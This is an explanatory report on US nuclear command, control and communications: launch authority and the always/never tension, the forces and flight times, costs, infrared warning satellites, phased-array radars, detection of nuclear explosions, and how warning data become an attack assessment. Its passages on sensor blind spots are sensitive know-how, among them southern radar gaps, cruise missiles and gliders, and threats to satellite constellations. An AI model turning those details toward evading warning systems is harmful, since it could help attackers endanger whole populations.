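# How nuclear command, control and communications systems work

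## What a nuclear command system must do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the combination of people, procedures, equipment and links through which a state directs its nuclear forces. It includes the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the command posts where officers assess the sensor data, the secure circuits on which a national leader confers with commanders, and the receivers that pick up the resulting order in submarines, bombers and missile launch centers. Every nuclear-armed state has some form of NC3, and the United States has published more about its own than any other state.

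American documents separate the authority to use nuclear weapons, which belongs to the president alone, from the means of exercising it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), in its chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, defines nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations, through established lines of command. The system includes communications because the president's orders have no effect unless they reach the forces. According to the chapter, the system must ensure that forces begin and end nuclear operations when the president orders them to, and must prevent anyone else from gaining access to a weapon, stealing one or setting one off.

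### Always and never

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a strict "always/never" requirement, whose two parts conflict. The military must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without that order. *When the World's at Stake*, in War on the Rocks, credits the phrase to the political scientist Peter Feaver. Positive control is the assurance that forces will carry out an authorized order, and negative control is the assurance that no weapon will be used without authority or go off by accident.

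A code lock shows how the two requirements conflict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the American military's doctrine for nuclear operations, describes the permissive action link, a device that blocks the arming or launching of a weapon until someone enters the right code. Suppose that a distant headquarters holds the code and sends it only with a launch order. The crew cannot fire on its own, but it also cannot retaliate if an enemy destroys the headquarters before the code is sent. Commanders could give the crew the code in advance so that it could retaliate without the headquarters, but then the lock would no longer stop the crew from firing without an order.

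Predelegation, in which a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, raises the same difficulty, but with authority instead of a code. A chapter on predelegation in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds that early nuclear policymakers also demanded far stricter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional arms. Some measures that support civilian control make the always/never problem worse.

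Some improvements, such as a second radio link that carries the same authenticated order, make the order more likely to arrive without giving anyone new power to fire. The hard choices concern measures that move codes or authority closer to the weapon, and states have made them differently. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* points out that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds, because they cannot risk their force failing in the worst case. Such a state might look cautious in peacetime but be much less so in a crisis.

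American engineers have set numerical limits for "never" in the weapons themselves. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2016* (2016) states that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For a credible accident, such as an aircraft crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million per event. The handbook also distinguishes safety from reliability, because a nuclear weapon must stay safe even when its parts fail and nobody steps in, whereas an airliner's safety depends on working engines and landing gear and a pilot who can intervene.

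Performance on the "always" requirement is also measured, though few of the figures are public. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an instruction from U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for American long-range nuclear forces, and finds that it treats NC3 as a testable system whose procedures have a measured reliability. This reliability is a narrower measure than the probability that the whole system would work during a nuclear war, which no peacetime test can establish.

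### The five functions

The 2020 handbook divides NC3 into situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) had already used the same five terms. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of the Biden administration's nuclear policy, also names five functions but words them differently. The table shows both lists, with descriptions based on the 2016 handbook.

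| Function in the handbooks | What it involves | Nearest function in the 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Gathering, assessing and sharing information on friendly and enemy forces, possible targets and world events | Detection, warning and attack characterization |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Adaptive nuclear planning |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons | Decision-making conferencing |
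| Force direction | Implementing decisions to use, stop using, disable or destroy weapons | Receiving and executing presidential orders; also part of "enabling the management and direction of forces" |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces | The rest of "enabling the management and direction of forces" |

Military doctrine supports much of this pairing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2020 publication places warning and attack characterization under situation monitoring, and receiving and distributing presidential orders under force direction. The split in the last two rows is an inference from the wording. The top of the review's list concentrates on recognizing an attack, whereas situation monitoring also covers the readiness of a country's own forces and even the news. "Adaptive" planning suggests revising plans during a crisis more than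 the years of preparation before one.

The 2022 list is still the most recent from a formal posture review. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the Pentagon decided this year to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead of a new posture review.

Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, reduces the functions to understanding the situation, deciding what to do and doing it. That summary leaves out force management, the daily work of training crews, repairing missiles, moving weapons and supplying everything these require, before, during and after a crisis. Larsen also includes orders to disperse or deploy the forces. A president choosing among options can't rely on weapons that aren't ready, and so needs to know which submarines are at sea, how many missiles are out of service and how long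 crews would need to arm the bombers, an interval planners call generation time.

Several organizations share this work. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command has the long-range missiles, submarines and bombers, Transportation Command has the tanker aircraft that refuel the bombers, and other commands have the fighters that can carry nuclear bombs. The armed services keep administrative control of the people and equipment. They screen everyone with nuclear duties for reliability and competence. Under the two-person rule, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon.

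Force management can fail through ordinary mistakes. In August 2007 an Air Force bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its wing, and the crew did not know that the warheads were nuclear. People on the ground had lost track of which missiles were which, although no one had given a bad order through the command system and no message had been lost. Larsen writes that after a series of mistakes in 2007 and 2008, the Air Force created Global Strike Command so that one organization would focus solely on nuclear forces.

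### The forces and the time available

The United States has three kinds of long-range nuclear forces, together called the triad. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in underground silos, submarines carry ballistic missiles, and long-range bombers carry bombs and cruise missiles. In 2019, Larsen counted 400 ICBMs with one warhead each, 14 ballistic missile submarines and about 66 nuclear-capable bombers.

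Each kind makes different demands on the command system. ICBMs are continuously on alert and can respond fastest, but their silos do not move. Submarines at sea are the hardest for an enemy to find, but being under water makes them among the hardest for their own commanders to reach. Bombers need time to take off, and they are the only part of the triad that a president can call back after sending it, because no one can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

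A ballistic missile's flight has three phases, and the chance to detect it differs in each. In the boost phase, roughly the first three to five minutes for an ICBM, the engines give off heat that infrared satellites can detect. In the midcourse phase, which takes up most of the flight, the warheads coast through space and ground radars can track them. In the terminal phase, the last minute or so, the warheads fall through the atmosphere to their targets.

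An ICBM fired from Russia can reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. A submarine's missile might need only about 10 to 15 minutes if fired from off the coast, but could take nearly as long as an ICBM if fired from the submarine's home waters. Submarines could therefore strike a capital or a command post well before ICBMs launched at the same moment reached the missile silos, so leaders may have less time to decide whether to launch the missiles in those silos than the ICBMs' flight time alone would allow.

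Launch under attack is the practice of launching after sensors indicate an attack but before its warheads land. The main argument for keeping the option is that missiles in silos may not survive an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the ICBM force survivable "if launched before an incoming adversary attack arrives," a condition they do not attach to submarines. To launch under attack, the United States must detect the enemy's missiles, judge that they are real, obtain the president's decision, transmit the order and launch its own missiles, all within the flight time of the incoming missiles. The president would be acting on sensor data, and a mistake would be irreversible.

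The alternative is to wait until warheads have landed, which strategists call riding out the attack. Nuclear explosions on American soil would confirm that the attack was real. The president would have more time to learn its size and choose a response, but could lose many of the ICBMs and some of the command posts and communication links needed to order one. Retaliation would then depend mainly on submarines at sea and any bombers that had left their bases.

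A country that wants both options needs fast, trustworthy warning to launch under attack. To ride out an attack, it also needs communications that still work afterward and a surviving leader or lawful successor to use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) lists "launch on warning" separately from launch under attack, while other writers use the two terms interchangeably.

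### Size, cost and management

Nobody designed the American system as a whole. It began in the 1950s with a line of radars across the Arctic to detect Soviet bombers, and for years the Air Force and the Navy built incompatible equipment that could communicate only with their own forces. Larsen describes how the Air Force later added a new capability each time it identified a need. Each addition had a sound reason, but together they produced a tangled system that no analyst would have chosen.

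Even the number of parts is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in January, refers to "what some estimate as 250" ground, space and airborne systems. Six months earlier, the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning, Decision Support, and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) gave an estimate of more than 200, and in 2019 Larsen gave a figure of up to 160, depending on who was counting. The system is unlikely to have grown by more than half in seven years. The people counting probably drew the boundaries differently, for instance over whether a satellite, its ground station and its terminals make one system or three. The figure of 250 is best read as an order of magnitude.

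The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that operating, sustaining and modernizing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems will cost $154 billion over ten years, not adjusted for inflation. Early warning accounts for $78 billion of that, communications for $41 billion and command and control for $35 billion. About half of the total, $79 billion, pays for modernization, including a large expansion in the number of satellites that detect and track missiles. The total is a little under a fifth of the $817 billion that the office projects in budgets for nuclear forces. It assumes that every program stays on budget, though such programs often overrun. The office allows a further $129 billion for overruns across the nuclear forces but does not estimate NC3's share.

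Until 2018 no single commander was responsible for all of this. In October of that year Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis made the commander of Strategic Command head of what the Pentagon calls the NC3 enterprise, with responsibility for its operations, its requirements and the engineering that makes the parts work together. But the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment manages the portfolio of programs, and the Air Force, Navy and Space Force still buy and run most of the equipment. Congress has also set up an oversight council and, more recently, required an annual assessment of the NC3 budget.

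### What the public can know

Presidential directives set the requirements for NC3. These directives are secret, as are the war plans and the detailed emergency procedures. The government publishes posture reviews, military doctrine and budget documents, which congressional agencies analyze. These sources describe the system's organization and intended functions much better than its actual performance. The Pentagon's handbook, the fullest public description, calls itself unofficial and "neither authoritative nor directive," and refers readers to laws and directives for definitive guidance.

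Official assurances call for similar caution. In 2020 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the architecture had "no gaps or seams that adversaries could exploit." A year earlier Larsen had described more than two decades of neglect, and the Congressional Research Service reports continuing concern in Congress about cyberattack and physical attack. Outsiders cannot test the Joint Chiefs' statement, and a military that knew of such a gap would have strong reasons not to disclose it.

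Documents released under freedom of information law, such as the Strategic Command instruction that Hayes obtained through the Nautilus Institute, describe particular procedures in more detail, usually some years late. Retired officers and officials supply much of the rest from memory. Coverage is uneven even within the United States, where Larsen found the Navy considerably more reticent than the Air Force. Even less information is public for most other nuclear-armed states, and the Nautilus Institute observes that analysts often infer a country's command arrangements from its broader nuclear strategy. Such inferences can establish what a government would need its command system to do, but the system it has built may differ.

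## Satellites and radars that detect missile attack

The United States relies on two main kinds of sensor to warn of a missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines almost anywhere on Earth, usually within about a minute of launch. Large ground radars detect the warheads some minutes later and measure their paths far more precisely. Instruments on GPS satellites can also locate nuclear explosions. The exact sensitivity of this equipment is secret, but known physics sets firm limits on what each sensor can detect and how soon.

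### How an infrared satellite detects a launch

A rocket's exhaust plume consists largely of hot water vapor and carbon dioxide, which emit infrared light most strongly in narrow bands near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometers. Cooler water vapor and carbon dioxide in the air absorb the same wavelengths. They absorb most of the sunlight reflected by the ground and low clouds, so the lower atmosphere looks dark from above in these bands and a bright plume stands out. But they also absorb most of the plume's light until the missile has climbed above most of the water vapor, roughly 10 km up, which takes much of the first minute of flight. Some sensors add a band that passes through air more easily, which lets them detect a plume closer to the ground in clear weather but also picks up more of the background.

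A scanning sensor sweeps a line of detectors across the Earth, much as a photocopier scans a page. The oldest American warning satellites did this by spinning six times a minute, so they measured each spot once every ten seconds. The lower atmosphere hides an ICBM for the first minute of its boost phase, so such a satellite would get between 12 and 24 measurements during the rest of that phase. A staring sensor keeps a grid of detectors pointed at one area and records it continuously. It measures more often and is better at detecting dim or short-burning missiles, but it covers a smaller area.

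The raw images contain many bright spots, which engineers call clutter, that are not missiles. Sunlight glints off high clouds and water, and forest fires, gas flares and volcanoes give off heat. Software compares successive images and removes whatever has stayed the same. It then applies a brightness threshold, but any threshold low enough to catch faint missiles also produces false detections. The software therefore checks motion too, since a rocket accelerates along a smooth path while a gas flare stays in place. When several detections fit such a path, the software joins them into a track that records position, movement and brightness.

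Extending a missile's track backward to the ground gives the launch point, and the track's direction gives the heading. Changes in the missile's brightness help identify its type, because types differ in how long they burn and most dim briefly when one stage drops away and the next ignites. A single satellite measures direction but not distance, so the software must assume a typical climb to work out the missile's height. With two satellites watching from different angles, the software can triangulate the height.

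The signal ends when the engines stop. A warhead coasting through space is close to room temperature, and its faint glow peaks near 10 micrometers, far from the bands in which the plume was bright. In principle, the missile's position and velocity at burnout determine where it will land, since only gravity acts on it until it re-enters the air. But a missile on a 9,000 km flight reaches about 7 km per second, and an error of 10 meters per second in the measured speed moves the predicted impact by about 50 km. That is accurate enough to tell an attack on North Dakota from one on Washington, but it may not be enough to tell an attack on a missile field from one on a nearby town. Many missiles also carry several warheads on a small maneuvering stage, which releases them one by one after the main engines stop, so the satellite can count boosters but not warheads.

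### The warning satellites and their replacements

The first American system, the Defense Support Program (DSP), used satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up. A satellite in this orbit circles at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays over one region. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the military launched the first DSP satellite in 1970 and the last of 23 in 2007, and used the system to detect Iraqi missile launches in the 1991 Gulf War. The Space Force retired the final two satellites in September 2026.

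Their retirement leaves the operational mission to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). It has six satellites in geosynchronous orbit, each with a scanning and a staring sensor, and more sensors aboard other satellites in highly elliptical orbits. A geosynchronous satellite sits above the equator, so it views the Arctic at a grazing angle and cannot see the pole. A satellite in a highly elliptical orbit moves slowly through the highest part of its orbit, so it stays over the far north for hours at a time. This coverage matters because Russian submarines can launch missiles from the Arctic.

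The Space Force is preparing three programs to succeed its current satellites. Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) will again use a few large satellites in high orbits, but with more sensitive instruments. The other two programs will put larger numbers of smaller satellites into medium and low orbits. The Congressional Research Service puts the fiscal 2026 request for space-based missile warning and tracking at $3.5 billion, on top of an assumed $9.4 billion from a separate budget law.

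The dates and numbers in this table come mainly from *Missile Warning Satellites* and *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, two 2026 reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| System | Orbit | Number | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | Geosynchronous | 23 launched | Retired in September 2026 |
| SBIRS | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 10, including sensors on other satellites | Operating |
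| Next-Gen OPIR GEO | Geosynchronous | 2 | First satellite complete and awaiting launch |
| Next-Gen OPIR Polar | Highly elliptical | 2 | Launches planned for September 2028 and September 2030, but the Space Force wants to cancel |
| Medium-orbit satellites, first batch | Medium | 12 | Launches planned for May 2027 and February 2028 |
| Tracking Layer | Low | 72 in the third batch alone | Demonstration satellites in orbit since 2023; first operational batch more than a year late |

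The launch of the first Next-Gen OPIR satellite has slipped several times. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that it had moved from late 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest, and by February 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the date as May. Lockheed Martin had finished the satellite in January, four months late, and by then the obstacle was the rocket, United Launch Alliance's Vulcan. A Vulcan booster malfunctioned on February 12, and Breaking Defense's *Vulcan grounding could impact multiple Space Force, NRO satellite launches* (2026) named the warning satellite among the missions most likely to be affected. In July, GAO said the satellite would launch no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026.

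That date no longer looks achievable. In October, the Space Force moved some of its payloads to SpaceX rockets, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). Vulcan returned to flight on November 15, carrying commercial satellites, and suffered another anomaly, according to Jewett's *ULA Vulcan Rocket Suffers Anomaly During First Amazon Leo Launch* (2026). Aviation Week's *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time* describes it as the first mission ULA has lost. An unofficial launch tracker's entry for the warning satellite, *USSF-57*, still lists it on Vulcan, with a launch date of 2027.

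Defense Daily's *Space Force Again Moves To Terminate Next-Generation Missile Warning Polar Satellite Program* reports that the Space Force's fiscal 2027 budget request would end the polar satellite program, after spending of more than $3 billion, and leave the Arctic to the satellites in lower orbits. Those satellites are also late. GAO found that the first medium-orbit launch had slipped eight months over one year because of parts shortages and trouble fitting components together. The first operational Tracking Layer satellites were due to start launching in May 2026, 13 months behind plan. At the end of October, another tracker entry, *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer B* (2026), listed one of their five launches for 2027. If Congress agrees to the cancellation, coverage of the far north will depend on the aging SBIRS sensors until the new constellations work.

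### How a phased-array radar tracks a warhead

A radar sends out radio pulses and listens for echoes. The delay gives the object's distance. An echo from an object 4,000 km away returns after about 27 thousandths of a second. The frequency of the echo shifts with the object's speed toward or away from the radar. Early radars turned a dish to point the beam, which was too slow to follow many warheads at once.

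A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, with no moving parts. Its flat face holds hundreds or thousands of small antennas that all transmit the same signal. If they transmit in step, the waves reinforce one another straight ahead and largely cancel in other directions, forming a beam. If each antenna transmits slightly later than its neighbor, the beam tilts to one side. The phase difference needed between neighbors is 360° × (s/λ) × sin θ, where s is the spacing between antennas, λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle of the beam from straight ahead. With antennas half a wavelength apart, a beam 30° off center needs a phase difference of 90°, or a quarter of a wave. A computer sets these differences and can redirect the beam in a tiny fraction of a second.

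This speed lets one radar do several jobs almost at once. Most of the time it sweeps a narrow band just above the horizon, which any rising warhead must pass through. When it detects an echo, it sends more pulses to the same spot to check that the object is real, then measures the object's distance and direction every few seconds while continuing the sweep. A computer uses these measurements to calculate the object's position and velocity.

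The impact point can then be calculated in the same way as from the satellites' data at burnout, but with much better measurements. The radar tracks the warhead itself after it has separated from the booster, and does so for minutes, so random errors average out and the predicted impact area shrinks. The radar can also count separate objects, but decoys complicate the count because a light balloon follows the same path in space as a heavy warhead. Early-warning radars use wavelengths of around 70 cm, which are too long to show an object's shape in much detail.

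### Where the radars stand

Five upgraded early-warning radars form the core of the network. They are at Cape Cod in Massachusetts, Beale in California, Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in northern England. Each antenna face covers 120° of the compass. Four of the radars have two faces, and Fylingdales has three, so it covers the full circle. The Air Force gives their range as about 5,500 km. The radars also supply data to American missile defenses, one of several ways the warning and defense systems overlap.

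Two other radars also help warn of missile attack. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System (PARCS), in North Dakota, has a single face pointed north over Canada. The Army built it in the 1970s as part of a short-lived missile defense system. Because it is in the middle of the continent, it is better suited to counting warheads and predicting where they will land than to giving the earliest warning. Cobra Dane, on Shemya Island at the western end of Alaska's Aleutian chain, faces Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. It originally collected data on Soviet missile tests, which often ended there, and now contributes to missile warning, missile defense and tracking objects in orbit.

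The sites follow from the shape of the Earth. At these frequencies radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the planet's curve hides anything below the horizon. The ground distance at which an object at height h comes into view is

d = R · arccos(R / (R + h)),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The formula describes a right triangle. A line from the radar to an object on its horizon just touches the Earth's surface, so it meets the radius at the radar at a right angle. The radius is one side of the triangle, and the line from the Earth's center to the object, with length R + h, is the longest side. The angle at the center therefore has a cosine of R/(R + h), and multiplying that angle, in radians, by R converts it into distance along the ground.

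On the most fuel-efficient path between points 9,000 km apart, a warhead flies for about 30 minutes and peaks near 1,300 km. Earth's curvature hides a warhead at a height of 1,200 km from a ground radar until it is within about 3,600 km, measured along the ground. That distance is Earth's radius, 6,371 km, multiplied by 0.571 radians, the angle whose cosine is 6,371/7,571, or 0.8415. A descending warhead covers the ground at an average of about 5 km per second, so a radar beside the target would first detect it about 12 minutes before impact, when more than half of the flight was over.

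If the radar were 4,000 km closer to the attacker, roughly the distance between Washington and Pituffik, the missile would cross its horizon while still climbing, at a height of about 800 km and about 24 minutes before impact. This would double the warning time, which is why the United States keeps radars in Greenland and England and depends on Danish and British consent to do so. In practice, the radars do not search lower than about 3° above the horizon, which shortens the warning by up to a minute and a half at either distance. Even the closer radar detects nothing until about six minutes after launch, and for most of that time infrared satellites are the only source of warning.

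The same formula gives much shorter times for weapons that fly lower. The times in this table assume that the target is next to the radar.

| Object | Height | Distance to horizon | Assumed speed over the ground | Time to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM warhead near its peak | 1,200 km | 3,600 km | 5 km/s | 12 minutes |
| Warhead in low orbit | 200 km | 1,600 km | 7.5 km/s | 3.5 minutes |
| Hypersonic glider | 50 km | 800 km | 3 km/s | 4.5 minutes |
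| Cruise missile | 50 m | 25 km | 0.2 km/s | 2 minutes |

Radar coverage is thinnest to the south. All seven radars are north of the 39th parallel, because the shortest routes from Russia and China to the United States cross the Arctic and the North Pacific. The radars at Cape Cod and Beale face partly south over the Atlantic and Pacific, since the Air Force built them to detect missiles launched from submarines. Two similar radars, in Georgia and Texas, covered the approaches across the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean until the Air Force closed them in the 1990s. An older phased array at Eglin in Florida faces south, but its main job is tracking satellites, and public documents do not show how well it could replace the two closed radars.

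The gap would matter most against a weapon that enters a low orbit and drops out of it near the target. The Soviet Union deployed such a weapon from 1969 to 1983, partly to avoid America's northern radars, and China tested a glider on an orbital rocket in 2021. A flight from Russia over the South Pole would take over an hour, about twice as long as the northern route. Infrared satellites would still detect the launch at once, but it would resemble the launch of an ordinary satellite, and radar might not confirm the attack until the last few minutes.

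### Detecting nuclear explosions

Besides their navigation equipment, GPS satellites carry sensors that measure the light, X-rays and radio pulse from a nuclear explosion. These sensors are part of the United States Nuclear Detonation Detection System. The DSP satellites also carried detonation sensors.

A nuclear explosion in the air produces two flashes. The first comes from the new fireball. Within thousandths of a second, the shock wave heats the surrounding air until it becomes opaque and hides the hotter gas inside. As the shock wave spreads and cools, the air clears and the fireball shines through as the second flash. For a 20-kiloton weapon, the light is dimmest about a hundredth of a second after the explosion, and the second flash peaks between a tenth and two tenths of a second after it. These times are longer for larger weapons, so the timing also gives an estimate of the explosive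 power. Lightning can be very bright but does not follow this pattern.

The X-ray detectors detect explosions in space and at the top of the atmosphere, where there is too little air to form an ordinary fireball. They cannot detect explosions lower down because air absorbs X-rays. The radio receivers pick up the electromagnetic pulse and provide a check on the light sensors.

The navigation system's clocks allow it to locate an explosion precisely. Light from the explosion reaches each satellite at a slightly different moment, and a difference of one millionth of a second corresponds to 300 meters. With arrival times from four satellites, a computer can calculate the position, height and time of the explosion. A GPS receiver uses the same mathematics in reverse to find its own position. The constellation has about 30 satellites, spread so that at least four are above the horizon everywhere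 on Earth, and the system would still work if it lost a few.

In a war, these reports would confirm that an attack was real and show which places had been hit. They could also show commanders whether American weapons had exploded where intended. But they come too late to inform a decision to launch under attack.

Even a clear double flash can be disputed. On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, from an earlier detection program, recorded one over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion and suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite. Many intelligence analysts and outside researchers believed, and still believe, that it was a secret nuclear test. Only one satellite had recorded the flash, and its instrument could not locate it precisely. Detection by several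 GPS satellites with synchronized clocks would leave much less doubt today.

### What the sensors miss

None of these instruments can detect what a missile in flight is carrying. An infrared satellite measures the booster's plume, and the same booster can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Radar measures an object's size and path but not its contents. The sensors also cannot show why a missile was launched. One missile heading for the United States might be a deliberate limited strike, an unauthorized launch or a test gone wrong, and its track could look the same in each case. Officers have to judge the payload and the reason for the launch from the number of missiles, their apparent targets and the political situation.

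Low-flying cruise missiles evade the system almost entirely. Their small jet engines give off a tiny fraction of a rocket's heat, and clouds can hide them for the whole flight. If a radar searches no lower than 3° above the horizon, a missile 50 meters up would enter its beam less than a kilometer away, which is closer than the table suggests. The United States and Canada use separate air-defense radars and aircraft against them. Radar on an aircraft has a much more distant horizon, but keeping aircraft in the air around a whole continent is expensive.

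Hypersonic gliders are difficult to track after launch. Infrared satellites can detect the rocket that carries a glider, but the glider then separates and can turn as it travels through the upper atmosphere. Its target therefore cannot be predicted from the rocket's path at burnout, and it flies too low for distant radars to detect. Friction with the air heats the glider's surface enough to produce an infrared signal, but this signal is far weaker than that of a rocket plume and hard to detect from geosynchronous orbit. According to GAO, satellites are being moved to lower orbits partly to track these weapons.

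### What changes with many satellites

The main advantage of a low orbit is that the sensor is closer to its target. The light that reaches a sensor falls with the square of the distance, so a telescope 1,000 km from a glider collects about 1,300 times as much of its light as it would from 36,000 km. A smaller and cheaper instrument can then detect a dimmer object. Large numbers of low satellites can also view the same missile from several angles. In the plan GAO describes for the Tracking Layer, which the Space Force's Space Development Agency is building, each satellite's own processor turns raw images into a two-dimensional track and sends it to the ground. Software there combines tracks from different satellites into a three-dimensional one. The whole process has to happen in near real time. Most of the first operational satellites will have wide-view sensors that search without cues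 from other sources. A few will have narrower sensors that follow an object more accurately once another source has supplied its location.

Each low-orbit satellite, however, sees only a small area at a time. GAO cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that comparable coverage of the globe takes four satellites in geosynchronous orbit, eight in medium orbit or 72 in low orbit. A low-orbit satellite can see any one place for only about ten minutes, so several would have to track a single ICBM in turn. An error in passing the track from one satellite to the next could break it or make one missile look like two. Background clutter is also harder to remove when the scene below is moving quickly. The data should be better if the network works as planned, but good tracking depends on many more steps going right.

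A constellation of many low satellites is harder to destroy piecemeal than a few geosynchronous ones. Disabling one of four geosynchronous satellites would remove about a quarter of the coverage, while disabling one of 72 low satellites would remove little more than 1 percent. Geosynchronous satellites are also easy to find because they stay in almost the same place in the sky. An attacker would need far more weapons to open a lasting gap in a low constellation, and the attempt would be hard to mistake for an accident.

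This protection is weaker against anything that affects many satellites at once. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the possible placement of nuclear weapons in low orbit among Russia's anti-satellite efforts. A nuclear explosion there would fill the region with charged particles that wear out electronics over weeks or months. An American test in 1962 ruined several satellites this way, when only a couple of dozen were in orbit. The Tracking Layer's satellites also share laser links, which pass data between them, and a ground system with two operations centers. A cyberattack or software fault in these shared parts could do more damage than losing any one satellite.

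The low-orbit satellites will also need constant replacement because they last only about five years. The full network for tracking and data relay will have at least 300 to 500 of them, so the Space Force will have to build and launch some 60 to 100 a year to maintain coverage. A grounded rocket or a failing supplier could open a gap without any enemy action. GAO found that the agency was overestimating the readiness of some of its technology and that the commands that would use the data had little say in the requirements. The agency's schedule also leaves little time to correct mistakes. GAO reported in July that the first operational demonstration would take place in January 2027, 13 months after the agency had awarded contracts for the third batch.

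## How warning data become an attack assessment

An attack assessment is a commander's judgment of whether an attack is under way, who launched it, how large it is and what it will hit. The United States produces it through Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), the system that combines reports from satellites, radars and other sensors. Officers have a few minutes to answer these four questions, and sensor data help much more with some than with others.

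| Question | What sensor data can show | What else officers need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sensor working? | Test signals, and agreement or disagreement with other sensors | The crew's knowledge of faults, maintenance and interference |
| Is the object a missile? | The heat and motion of a rocket, then a radar track on a ballistic path | Lists of known satellites and planned launches |
| Is it an attack? | The number of missiles and where they seem likely to land | Intelligence on tests, exercises and alerts, and the state of relations with the country that launched |
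| What is its aim? | Which kinds of target are threatened, and in what order | Knowledge of the attacker's plans, fears and demands |

### What the site crew checks

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 handbook divides the process into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Surveillance starts with the crew that operates the sensor. Radar crews work at the radar, and the infrared satellite crew works at a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado.

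Strategic Command described the crews' work in a 2011 instruction, which it released with many passages blacked out. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) explains that a crew must first distinguish a real event from the aurora, solar glare, radio interference and satellites already in orbit. It then sorts missiles that threaten the United States, its forces or its allies from those that do not. For North America, the threatened area extends 100 nautical miles (185 km) out from the coast. Planned American and Canadian launches have their own category, so a scheduled launch from Florida should not cause alarm. The crew sends its findings to the command centers by data link, by voice or both.

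The exact wording of such voice reports is public only for a related network, which uses the same satellites to warn American forces abroad of shorter-range missiles. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) required an operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing a release button twice, to send a missile message. The site then opened a conference call and reported whether it had detected one launch or several, the country of origin, the heading, the areas at risk and the earliest time of impact. The missile warning center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, polled the other sites, and each one agreed, gave only the details on which it differed, or had nothing to report. The center could discard data it knew to be wrong before reading out a summary. A site that had reported a nonexistent missile had to cancel the report at once, by data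 message and by voice.

Commanders abroad accept more false reports to get warnings faster, because a short-range missile leaves troops little time to react. For warning of an attack on the United States, the 2011 instruction allows "little room for error." Yet the Buckley station supports both warning networks, so a fault there could affect both.

### From separate reports to one picture

Correlation means working out which reports describe the same event. Suppose a satellite detects three boosters and a radar later tracks five objects. The extra objects might be additional warheads, spent rocket stages or missiles that the satellite missed. Comparing the launch points, times and paths narrows the possibilities.

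Warning sites send the same data over two links, a fast one that might not survive an attack and a slower one that is more likely to survive. A report can therefore arrive twice, so software deletes the second copy to keep one missile from appearing as two.

Under the 2011 instruction, a group called the Missile and Space Domain correlates the reports, adds intelligence and makes a recommendation to the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters. Staff also check their automated displays by talking to the sensor sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how this worked in the 1980s. When launch data reached Cheyenne Mountain, the NORAD officer in charge contacted the sites while the Pentagon opened a conference with NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and ICBMs. The NORAD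 officer quickly told the others whether the launch threatened North America.

Calling the sites helps officers determine whether a sensor is working, since a display can look normal while the equipment feeding it is faulty. Officers also need to know what each type of sensor can observe. The 2011 instruction rates coverage of a threat area green at 75 percent or more, yellow from 25 to just under 75 percent, and red below 25 percent. If radar coverage is red, the absence of a radar track is weak evidence that no missile is there.

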